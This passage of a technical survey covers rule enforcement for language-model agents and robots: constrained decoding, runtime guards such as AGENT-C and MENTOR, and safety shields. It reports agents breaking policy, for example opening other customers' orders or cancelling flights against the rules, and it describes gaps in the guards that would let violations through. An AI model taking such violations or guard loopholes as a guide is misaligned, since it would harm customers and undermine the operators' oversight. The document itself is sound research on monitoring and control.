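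Even the weaker guarantee may not apply to the program that produced the results. For 64 tokens and the largest NFAs in the test, the published pseudocode takes the average of about 3.9 million samples, repeats this about 125 times for every pair of states, and runs the whole procedure 19 times. A single GPU cannot do this in 28 seconds, so the tested program almost certainly took far fewer samples than the proof requires.

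In practice the estimates were much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. Sun and Meel also computed c_HMM by brute force, which finished in time for 232 of the 500 tasks with Gemma. The worst relative error was 0.00315. If the error were no larger for any text, the same proof would limit the total variation distance to about 0.2 for 64 tokens, which is at least informative. But the measurements cover only the texts that the decoder wrote, on the tasks where brute force finished in time.

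All these figures compare NFA-LM with exact look-ahead under the HMM, so they do not bound the gap between the HMM and the language model. Ctrl-G has the same gap, although its look-ahead involves no sampling.

Two limitations suggest that the gap will be large for some rules. An HMM with 128 hidden states can carry at most 7 bits from the earlier text to the later text, and one with 32,768 can carry at most 15. Whether an agent will write a log entry may depend on an instruction it received thousands of tokens earlier, and so few bits can hold little of that detail. Distillation also does little to correct errors about rare events. Suppose that after a certain token the language model has a 0.1% chance of obeying the rule, but the HMM estimates 1%. This tenfold error can add as little as 0.007 to the KL divergence that training minimises. The error would cancel out if it were the same for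 every candidate token, but if it affects only one, the decoder chooses that token up to ten times too often.

The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. When Zhang and colleagues ran GeLaTo with HMMs from different stages of training, BLEU scores rose as the HMM came closer to GPT2-large. This suggests that the gap between the two models affects the text, but BLEU does not measure how far the outputs are from p(x | rule).

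### Correcting the companion's errors

A decoder can reduce the gap by using the companion only to propose tokens and then weighting the results by the language model's probabilities. Dang and colleagues do this in probabilistic globally constrained decoding (P-GCD), which adds an HMM to their budget-aware mask and runs inside the particle method.

They treat the automaton as an HMM whose hidden states are its edges, an idea that Dang and Ermon later carried over to diffusion models. Multiplying this HMM by the companion gives a larger HMM, with one hidden state for each pair of an edge and a companion hidden state. For a DFA, the result is exactly the companion's distribution conditioned on the rule. If the companion has H hidden states and the automaton has E edges, a direct calculation would take (H · E)² operations for each change of hidden state. Handling the two parts separately takes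 H² · E + H · E² operations, about 90 times fewer for 1,024 hidden states and 100 edges.

P-GCD proposes each token from a weighted combination of the language model and the conditioned companion. The program can also use the look-ahead when it decides which particles to keep. In the running example, this lets it favour *auth, auth* over *auth, read* after the second event, one step earlier than plain weights allow. As the number of particles grows, the weighted outputs approach p(x | rule) for the language model itself, provided the proposals can reach every valid output. A poor companion then increases the number of particles needed but does not change the limit. With NFAs, the weights also correct the proposals' bias towards texts with several accepting paths.

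Dang and colleagues also measured how many of their JSON function calls were correct:

| Method | 2 particles | 16 particles | Time per token, relative to normal decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix mask | 68.2% | 69.7% | 1.08 |
| P-GCD, 1,024 hidden states | 68.6% | 71.5% | 3.1 |
| P-GCD, 16,384 hidden states | 69.2% | 71.6% | 10.2 |

Sampling for the companion took about two hours on one graphics processor, and training it took up to three hours. The larger HMM more than tripled decoding time and raised accuracy by 0.6 points with two particles and 0.1 points with 16. With enough particles, their weights make most of the correction, so a small companion is sufficient. Some of the advantage over the prefix mask comes from avoiding unfinished calls, which a budget-aware mask would also have prevented.

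The database queries allow a comparison with the budget-aware mask. The HMM for this test had 1,024 hidden states, and the table gives the share of correct results:

| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| P-GCD | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle there is no correction, and the companion gave worse results than either mask. With eight particles, P-GCD was only 0.1 points ahead of the budget-aware mask. That mask adds little decoding time, so for queries like these a developer would do better to use the computing time for more particles.

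The look-ahead helped more on CommonGen, where P-GCD's sentences had clearly higher BLEU scores than those from a prefix mask with the same number of particles. This is likely because a half-written query usually has some natural ending that fits the grammar, so c is similar for most permitted tokens. But a half-written sentence that still lacks two of its keywords may have very few natural endings that include both.

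## Rules over the tool calls of software agents

So far, an event such as *read* has been only a name. A real tool call also has arguments, such as an order number, and returns an output, such as a user ID or an error message. Whether an agent may make a call often depends on these values and on stored data. In the camera case, the rule has to compare the user ID that an earlier call returned with the owner of the order in the current call.

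### Rules that mention data

A finite automaton over event names cannot make this comparison, because it would need a separate state for every user who might have logged in, and the number of users has no fixed limit. Even with a fixed number of customers, the automaton can become too large. If every *read* of a customer's record requires a *log* entry for the same customer, the number of states doubles with each additional customer, as it did with separate access logs for several databases.

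Xiao and colleagues keep the automaton and move the data into the labels. Their monitor stores facts such as the caller's identity and running totals such as the number of refunds. At each call, it checks which of the rules' conditions are true, for example "this argument equals the stored user ID", and passes only these true-or-false values to the automaton. With k conditions there are at most 2^k different events, so the alphabet is finite again. In the running example, *read* splits into two events, one for the authenticated customer's own record and one for any other record, so the automaton can permit the first and block the second.

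Anand and colleagues track a rule separately for each thing it concerns. In their travel example, every pair of cities has its own record of progress, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) collects the values that occur in a trace, such as the names of all files the agent has read, and tests the rule once for each value. AGENT-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, keeps the data in the trace and gives the whole trace to a solver.

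### How AGENT-C checks a call

AGENT-C records four things about each event: the tool, its arguments, the relevant stored data just before the call, and the output. Developers write rules using five basic forms, which they can join with "and", "or" and "not":

- Forall: every call to a tool meets a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to a tool meets a condition.
- Before: a call to one tool requires an earlier call to another.
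- After: a call to one tool requires a later call to another.
- Seq: two particular calls both occur, in the given order.

Before and After have the same structure as Rules A and B, with conditions on the data added. The authentication rule for the camera case uses Before. An agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a user by email, the lookup succeeded, the user it returned owns the order, and the order exists. AGENT-C translates this into first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects (∀) or about at least one (∃). If o_t is the order number in the call at step t, the rule becomes

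∀t [ open_t → ∃t′ < t ( lookup_t′ ∧ output_t′ ≠ error ∧ owner(o_t) = output_t′ ∧ exists(o_t) ) ].

This single formula covers any number of users and orders.

When the model proposes a call, AGENT-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, including formulas about numbers and text. Here it looks for later events that would satisfy the rules, given the events so far. If it finds a solution, at least one continuation of the run obeys the rules, and AGENT-C executes the call. A prefix mask applies the same test to a token instead of a whole call. Neither method takes into account how many steps are left.

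In one test, a customer correctly identified herself as Sophia Hernandez and then asked to return a laptop from an order that belonged to Ethan Thomas. The agent could open that order only if an earlier lookup had returned Thomas's user ID, but the only lookup in the trace had returned Hernandez's. The formula therefore had no solution, so AGENT-C blocked the call, and the agent passed the case to a human employee.

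The solver may also time out after two minutes. AGENT-C executes a call only if the solver has found a solution, so a timeout may block a permitted call but cannot allow a forbidden one.

An After rule cannot refer to the output of the later call, so a *log* call that returns an error would still satisfy Rule B in AGENT-C. Anand and colleagues allow rules to mention outcomes, so a rule can require a successful booking rather than just an attempt.

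### What happens after a rejection

With open-weight models, AGENT-C controls generation directly. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a word in place of a number, AGENT-C discards only that argument and has the model write it again. Once the call is complete, AGENT-C reads the stored data and runs the solver. If the solver finds no solution, AGENT-C goes back to the tool's name and has the model choose again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely.

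Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities of all possible tokens, so AGENT-C can only check their models' calls once they are complete. If it rejects a call, it sends the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared this resampling with backtracking on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using customer-service tasks for an online shop. With resampling, the agent used 600 output tokens per step and completed 36.5% of the tasks, compared with 359 tokens and 42.1% with backtracking.

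If the retries run out, AGENT-C calls a harmless extra tool that adds an error message to the model's input, and the run continues. The message lists possible reasons for the failure, so the model can try something else. In one case, Qwen3-8B tried to open an order straight away. After AGENT-C rejected the call, the model authenticated the customer by name and zip code and completed the task.

For closed models, the message may matter more than the resampling. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, where a model almost always picks its most probable token, so resending an unchanged prompt would usually produce the same rejected call.

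When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, the solver checks whether the rules allow the run to end. If an obligation is still open, AGENT-C ends the run with an error status. The proof that runs obey the rules covers only runs that end without this status. AGENT-C therefore enforces Rule A exactly, but it only flags a violation of Rule B when the agent stops with a *log* missing. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses static verification to check temporal rules before the run, including rules that require something to happen eventually.

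### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing another person's booking. They measured conformance, the share of runs that obey the rules, and utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes while obeying them.

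| Model | Conformance, model alone | Conformance, AGENT-C | Utility, model alone | Utility, AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 66.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

The utility figures come from the ICLR version of the paper by Kamath and colleagues and match its detailed results. The abstract of the December 2025 version gives higher figures, rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, but these do not follow from the paper's tables. In both versions, the gain is between three and five percentage points.

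The conformance figures combine ordinary and adversarial tasks. On the ordinary tasks alone, both models obeyed the policy about 86% of the time without any guard. Claude's rate on ordinary tasks was 93% for retail and 70% for airlines, but its rate on the adversarial retail tasks was 24%.

The open models had more to gain. Kamath and colleagues also compared AGENT-C with two other guards on these models. One was DynaGuard, the language-model judge from the camera case. The other was AgentSpec, a system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun in which developers write rules that consist of a trigger, conditions to check and an action to take, such as rejecting the call. A program then applies these rules during the run, without a language model. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks:

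| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard made violations less common but rejected so many calls that the agent completed fewer retail tasks than with no guard. AgentSpec did much better, with slightly higher utility than AGENT-C on airline tasks. The agent's violations under AgentSpec included forbidden flight cancellations and attempts to open other customers' orders.

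With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under AGENT-C, compared with 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. The slowdown was proportionally larger for Qwen3-8B, which took 331 seconds per retail task instead of 149. Some of the extra time may come from steps that the unguarded agent skipped, such as authentication. AGENT-C needed about 3% more graphics memory than an unguarded agent, while DynaGuard needed 20% more because it runs a second model.

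Checking rules with an automaton avoids the call to a solver. Xiao and colleagues report that their checks take orders of magnitude less time per call than guards based on language models or trained classifiers, with competitive accuracy on four benchmarks.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues measured conformance by checking each finished trace against the specified policies, and describe no separate scorer. AGENT-C had already blocked every call that would have broken those policies, so its proof implies a score of 100%. The result is a useful test of the software, since a programming error could have let violations through, but it does not measure how well the rules represent the shop's policy.

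The τ-bench policy requires the customer's explicit consent before the agent changes an order. In AGENT-C, the agent records this consent by calling a special tool, and the rule checks only that the call took place. A trace can therefore satisfy the rule even if the customer never agreed.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the policy text. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached the same 100% conformance and 42.1% utility as with the handwritten ones. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile and call both correct, but the versions differ in a way that did not affect the scores. The handwritten version requires the profile to belong to the user whom the lookup returned. The generated version requires a successful lookup but does not compare the two user IDs, so a logged-in customer could get the agent to open somebody else's profile.

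AGENT-C also had a harm rate of 0% on the adversarial tasks. This follows from its 100% conformance, because a run counts as harmful only if the agent breaks the rules and completes the forbidden request.

Utility is a more independent measure, because τ-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task. But a run that breaks a rule counts as a failure even if the agent did everything the customer wanted. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B obeyed the rules in 37.7% of retail runs, so its utility could not exceed that figure. Some of AGENT-C's gain in utility may therefore come from tasks that the unguarded agent also completed, but while breaking a rule.

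The comparison with AgentSpec partly reflects what each rule language can express. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data that tools store, such as the owner of an order. AgentSpec therefore lost points on policies it could not fully represent. The difference might be smaller for a developer whose rules depend only on earlier calls and their arguments.

### Newer models and separate scoring

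Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. In October 2026, Anand and colleagues published tests with newer but mostly small agents. They scored the runs with the benchmarks' own evaluators instead of the rules they enforced.

MENTOR starts from manuals written for people, which Claude Opus 5 translated into temporal rules and conditions on tool-call arguments. During a run, a smaller language model turns the task description and free-text tool outputs into labels, and a program then checks each call against the rules. If the program blocks a call, it cites the relevant passage of the manual and suggests a call that the rules permit.

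The table shows the share of tasks in which all five runs passed, for three of the four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark the same group developed. MANTRA's retail and airline tasks are adapted from a successor to τ-bench.

| Agent | Guard | Operations | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | none | 62% | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MENTOR | 77% | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 64% | 23% | 55% |
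| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MENTOR | 72% | 26% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. MENTOR also helped on AgentOrca, a benchmark from other researchers. On AgentOrca's banking tasks, the share rose from 82% to 90% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1-8B.

These figures are far below 100% for several reasons. Requiring five successes out of five is strict, and an agent can fail a task without breaking any rule. The translated rules may differ from the evaluator's, and the labelling model can make mistakes. MENTOR also stops enforcing obligations late in a run. On MANTRA, it no longer blocks *done* after 25 tool calls, even if an obligation is still outstanding. This prevents endless runs, but eventual rules are not guaranteed as a result.

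Anand and colleagues also compared several guards on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. One of them, Progent, uses a language model to write and revise rules during the run, and a program checks each tool call against those rules.

| Guard | Operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| MENTOR, advice in text | 72% | 40% |
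| MENTOR, advice and token control | 57% | 25% |

Guards that only block calls often left the agent stuck. In one task, the customer asked for a business-class flight that the manual did not allow, and the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 of those the agent booked nothing. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it misclassified each one as needing the customer's confirmation.

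Token control blocks forbidden tool names and raises the probability of useful ones as the model writes. Compared with advice alone, it lowered Gemma's results but helped Llama 3.1-8B, which often failed to follow the advice. The program still has to check the finished call, because two arguments that are each acceptable may be forbidden together.

The comparison does not include AGENT-C. Anand and colleagues say its code had not been released, although the paper by Kamath and colleagues links to a repository.

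Elkoussy and Perez tested larger open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, on artificial procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. Their monitor checks every proposed call and leaves eventual rules until the end. They compared two responses to a violation:

- Block and warn: the monitor rejects the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models, with the largest gains for the weakest, and slightly reduced it for two strong ones.
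- Forced termination: the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule. This gave the lowest compliance of all settings for four of the seven models, because they had no chance to recover.

Neither response makes violations impossible. The milder one lets an agent proceed if it persists, and the stricter one can end a run before the agent has completed the required steps. The results suggest that an exact guard should let the agent continue after a rejection, as AGENT-C and MENTOR do.

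### Building an agent around its rules

Temporal rules can guide how an agent works as well as prevent harm. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) presents Autogrammar, an agent that learns the grammar of a query language from records of valid and invalid queries. Other models can then use the grammar to avoid syntax errors.

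At each step, a language model chooses from a short list of actions, such as proposing a grammar, testing it, changing the set of examples or returning the result. LTL rules limit the choice. If the model picks a forbidden action, the program rejects it and asks again. One rule prevents the agent from wasting time by testing the same grammar twice without first changing the examples. The formula printed for this rule is stricter than that, because an extra "always" forbids a second test even after the examples have changed. Another rule requires the agent to return a result once its time is up.

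Some guarantees need no temporal rule. Autogrammar cannot train on the test data, for instance, because none of its actions gives access to them.

Cheang and colleagues compared a version with few restrictions to one with efficiency rules and a limit of 120 minutes. For Amazon's CloudWatch query language, the first version took 461 minutes on average, so the reported 3.8-fold saving essentially reflects the time limit. The share of invalid queries that the grammars caught fell from 55.5% in the first version to 17.6% in the second. Their precision, which here appears to mean the share of rejected queries that really were invalid, barely changed, from 99.9% to 98.9%. For two other query languages, neither measure changed significantly. The experiment did not measure how often the model proposed forbidden actions, so it provides little evidence about the overhead of the retries.

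Asking the model again until it picks a permitted action produces the same probabilities as masking the forbidden actions, if the prompt stays the same and the attempts are independent. It therefore distorts the distribution over whole runs in the same way. AGENT-C's penalties and error messages change the probabilities further. None of these systems is designed to sample from p(x | rule).

### What the trace has to contain

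A monitor can check a rule only if the trace contains the information the rule mentions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded runs from two existing agent security benchmarks. It concluded that the value of such checks depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. For example, if a trace does not record where a piece of data came from, a monitor cannot check a rule about the data's origin.

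General-purpose rules can also interrupt normal work. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), generic obligations raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. These false alarms did little harm because the study was offline, but a guard that enforced the same obligations would have interfered with those runs. Developers therefore probably have to write obligations for their own tools and procedures.

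## Rules whose outcome depends on the environment

A decoder or guard controls what an agent emits, but not how the environment responds. If the separate service that writes the log is down, the agent can repeat its *log* call until the budget runs out, and the record it has read stays unlogged.

Research on synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from logical rules, separates controllable events, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable events, which its environment chooses. For example, the agent can choose to call the log service but not whether the call succeeds. A rule that mentions both kinds of event turns the run into a game. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks a response, and the two together determine the automaton's next state. Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, even if it isn't hostile, in order to cover every response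 it might give.

### Computing the winning region

In a safety game, the agent wins if the run never reaches a bad state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can ensure this against every possible sequence of responses. A program finds it by elimination:

1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Remove each state in which the environment can answer every action with a move out of the set.
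3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out.

A shield is a component that permits an action only if every possible response keeps the run inside the winning region.

For Rules A and B with a fixed budget, a game state consists of the automaton's state and the number of events left. The bad states are q3, and q2 with no events left. Suppose any *log* call may fail, leaving the automaton's state unchanged. From q2 with one event left, *auth*, *read*, *other* and a failed *log* all lead to q2 with none left, so the program removes the state with one left. It then removes q2 with two events left for the same reason, and eventually q2 with any number left. In q1, a *read* leads to q2, but the other three actions keep the automaton in q1, so the program keeps q1. It also keeps q0. The winning region is therefore q0 and q1, and the agent can stay in it only by never reading a record.

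The budget-aware mask would have permitted the *read*, because at least one continuation ends with a successful *log*. In the game, such a continuation is not enough if the environment can prevent it.

A rule is realisable if the agent has a strategy that obeys it in every environment. Rule B is realisable, because an agent that never reads obeys it. If the agent must also read at least one record, the two requirements are still consistent, because the trace *auth, read, log* satisfies both. But together they are unrealisable if the log service can fail.

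The shield in this example is maximally permissive, meaning that it blocks only what it must to stay safe. It still blocks every *read*, even if the log service has worked a thousand times in a row. The existence of a maximally permissive shield also depends on the budget. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) cites a result that a most general winning strategy exists only for safety games. If there is no budget and the log service always works, an agent in q2 may delay the *log* by any finite number of events, but a shield that permits all of these delays also lets the agent put off the *log* forever.

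A developer can often avoid the problem by reversing the order, so that the agent may read a record only after the service has confirmed a log entry for the planned access. If the service is down, the agent cannot read the record, but it never breaks the rule. However, the log may list accesses that never took place.

### What the agent may assume

The other remedy is to assume something about the environment. The table shows when an authenticated agent can read a record and still guarantee Rule B:

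| Assumption about the log service | When the agent may read |
|---|---|
| Every call succeeds | At least one event is left after the *read* |
| Each entry goes through by the third attempt | At least three events are left after the *read* |
| Repeated attempts succeed eventually | Never with a fixed budget, at any time without one |
| Any call may fail | Never |

The "eventually" assumption is an example of Zhu's point that assumptions about the environment need infinite traces even when the agent's task is finite. The task will end, but nobody can say in advance how many responses from the environment it will take.

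Choosing an assumption is difficult even for small rules. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a hardware component that must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything directly after a "cancel" signal or another grant. If the environment sends "cancel" at every step, the component can never grant a request. Assuming that "cancel" never occurs makes the rules realisable, but a component built on this assumption could ignore the signal. It is enough to assume that every request is eventually followed by a step without "cancel". Weaker assumptions also suffice, and Chatterjee and colleagues show that sometimes no single weakest one exists.

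The environment must also be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does, and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes this condition in its definition. Otherwise, the agent may be able to make the assumption false. Suppose a developer assumes that "at least one *log* call succeeds" and asks for a strategy that obeys Rule B whenever this is true. An agent that reads records and never calls the log service meets this requirement, because the assumption is false if the agent makes no calls. The developer can avoid this problem by assuming instead that "if the agent keeps calling, a call succeeds", which remains true when the agent makes no calls.

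### How hard it is to find a strategy

De Giacomo and Vardi proved in 2015 that deciding whether an LTLf rule is realisable is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every correct algorithm needs time doubly exponential in the rule's length in the worst case. This lower bound holds without any unproven conjecture, whereas NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP.

Both exponentials come from building the rule's DFA. The algorithm then solves the game on that DFA. The agent has to reach an accepting state, so the algorithm works in the opposite direction from the elimination above. It starts with the set of accepting states and repeatedly adds any state in which some action leads into the set however the environment responds. This takes time linear in the number of DFA states, so once a developer has a DFA of manageable size, accounting for the environment adds little computation.

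De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* that the worst case does not get harder if the agent can observe only some of the events. The usual method, which tracks every situation the agent might be in, would add a third exponential, but their construction avoids it. Assumptions written in LTLf also leave the problem 2EXPTIME-complete, according to *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023). For the pure-past logic in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, synthesis takes only single-exponential time.

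### Shields for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may break a rule many times before it learns to obey. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses safety games to prevent these violations both during and after training. The method combines the rule's automaton with a second automaton that roughly describes how the environment can behave, then solves the resulting game to produce a shield. The shield can be placed before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices.

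One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and a level of 100 breaks the rule. A monitor that checked only the next second would permit opening the valve at 97 litres and could no longer prevent an overflow.

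Alshiekh and colleagues report how long it took to compute shields for small grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank, and none took more than two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the second automaton describes. If the tank fills faster than 2 litres per second, the run moves to a state that counts as won in the game, because the agent only has to follow the rule in environments that fit the description. From then on, the shield permits every action unless a developer adds a fallback.

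### Bounding a risk instead of excluding it

A shield of this kind blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a road or in a warehouse, that may be nearly every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed a looser shield that uses the probabilities of the environment's responses. It blocks an action only if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a chosen factor.

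Limiting the risk of each action separately does not limit the total risk, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out. In one of its examples, an agent takes three steps. It can accept or avoid a 10% risk of failure at each of the first two, and it cannot avoid a 10% risk at the third. Suppose the total risk may be at most 20%. Accepting one optional risk brings the total to 19%, but accepting both brings it to 27.1%. A shield that allows up to twice the minimum risk permits both, because each one on its own raises the risk from 10% to only 19%.

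Heck and colleagues also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. Suppose the limit is 50% and an agent lands in one of two places with equal probability, each offering a safe action and one that is certain to fail. The agent is acceptable if it would choose the failing action in at most one of the two places. When an agent in the first place chooses the failing action, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the second.

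A shield therefore has to fix some of these decisions in advance. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It keeps the risk within the limit, but in their tests it permitted no more than a classical shield. Their "optimistic" shield assumes the best and blocks only clearly dangerous actions, but it can exceed the limit. A third design starts from the safest actions and considers recorded choices one at a time, permitting each only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. It is safe and permits much more than the pessimistic shield, though it may need many recorded choices.

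During operation, this third shield may be updated only between runs. If it could change during a run, it would permit the failing action in whichever of the two places the agent reached, and the total risk would be 100%.

### When the sensors may be wrong

All these shields need to know the current state. A robot usually estimates it from camera images with a neural network, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction uses held-out images to set the size of these sets so that a new set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

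The test used a simulated robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. The network sorts each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and the robot can go left, right or straight on. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway. But the sets of possible states grew, and more often no action was safe in every state, which left the robot stuck. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that uses a single estimate, but at the higher levels it completed fewer runs.

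The 95% guarantee applies to each image separately, so it is weaker over a whole run. If errors were independent, there would be a 79% chance that the true state falls outside the set at least once in 30 images. The figure also holds only if the images resemble the held-out ones, but a shield changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the total risk only for perfect perception and runs that never get stuck. If the shield permits actions with a risk of up to λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in their tests, the bound for 30 steps is 96%, which rules out very little. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) models the network's error rates explicitly and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating them from finite data.

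### Robots driven by foundation models

Large pretrained models, often called foundation models, can turn an instruction such as "find an alarm clock" into a robot's movements. Some systems enforce rules on the written plan, and others on each movement.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025) enforces rules on the plan. A language model first translates the user's command into LTL. It paraphrases the command 20 times and writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. A program groups logically equivalent formulas and selects the largest group. This voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone tasks and from 87.4% to 95.2% for a robot arm. A second language model, Llama2-7b with extra training on efficient plans, writes the plan step by step under a prefix mask built from the formula.

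The drone had to visit rooms in a simulated building, and the arm had to move coloured blocks into boxes. Each command contained one to five constraints, such as not visiting the black room before the orange one. The table gives the share of 500 plans per task that met the whole specification:

| Planner | Drone | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt only | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| Safety Chip (GPT-4, asked again after each violation) | 84.4% | 73.2% |
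| SELP without the mask | 80.8% | 69.6% |
| SELP without the extra training | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% |

The ablation results for SELP are more informative than the comparison with GPT-4, an old model. The mask added 14 points for the drone and 24 for the arm. It made the drone's routes about 8% slower and raised planning time from 2.9 to 6.4 seconds. Without the extra training, the masked planner completed only 84.6% of the drone tasks, which fits the general weakness of prefix masks. Wrong translations may explain much of SELP's remaining failures, because the mask enforces whatever formula it receives.

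SELP guarantees that the drone's plan satisfies the formula, but not that its flight will. It plans as if each step will have its intended effect, and Wu and colleagues note that they built no feedback mechanism. For example, wind could carry the drone into the forbidden black room even though the plan satisfies the formula.

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) enforces rules on the robot's movements themselves. The rules are written in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measured quantities and time limits, as in "stay out of this area for the next 60 steps". At each step, a simple model of the robot's dynamics predicts where every possible action would take the robot, and the decoder masks actions predicted to break a rule. A softer version lowers the probability of these actions according to how badly they would break the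 rule.

They tested both versions on SPOC, a foundation model that searches for objects in simulated homes. One rule kept the robot out of certain zones, and the other kept it inside permitted ones. The figures are averages over 200 runs:

| Method | Avoids zones | Finds object | Stays inside | Finds object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC alone | 72% | 82.5% | 78% | 81.5% |
| Turn on the spot if the action is unsafe | 97% | 72% | 100% | 72% |
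| Mask | 97% | 72.5% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Softer version | 93% | 76% | 95.4% | 80.2% |

Kapoor and colleagues prove that the masked robot obeys the rule if it moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts. Even in simulation, 3% of masked runs entered a forbidden zone, so some condition of the proof failed. For example, the model's prediction may have been wrong, or the mask may have left no action to choose.

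Predicting a single step is enough to enforce "never enter this zone" but not "reach a charger within 150 steps". *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) therefore adds a backup controller trained only to satisfy the rule. For each possible action, the program simulates taking that action and then following the backup controller until the time limit. The robot may take the action only if the simulated run satisfies the rule.

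In their main test, the robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. They ran three foundation models 200 times each with two different backup controllers, called Funnel and TGPO. The robot obeyed the rule in every run with a backup controller and in none without. The table shows how often it found the laptop:

| Foundation model | No rule enforced | Funnel | TGPO |
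|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The choice of backup controller matters because the program blocks any action from which that controller would fail, even if a better one could still succeed. The program therefore permits only some of the actions that a shield built from the full winning region would permit. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that TGPO leaves fewer actions available. SPOC learned only by imitating examples, and its performance dropped most when the rule forced it off its usual path.

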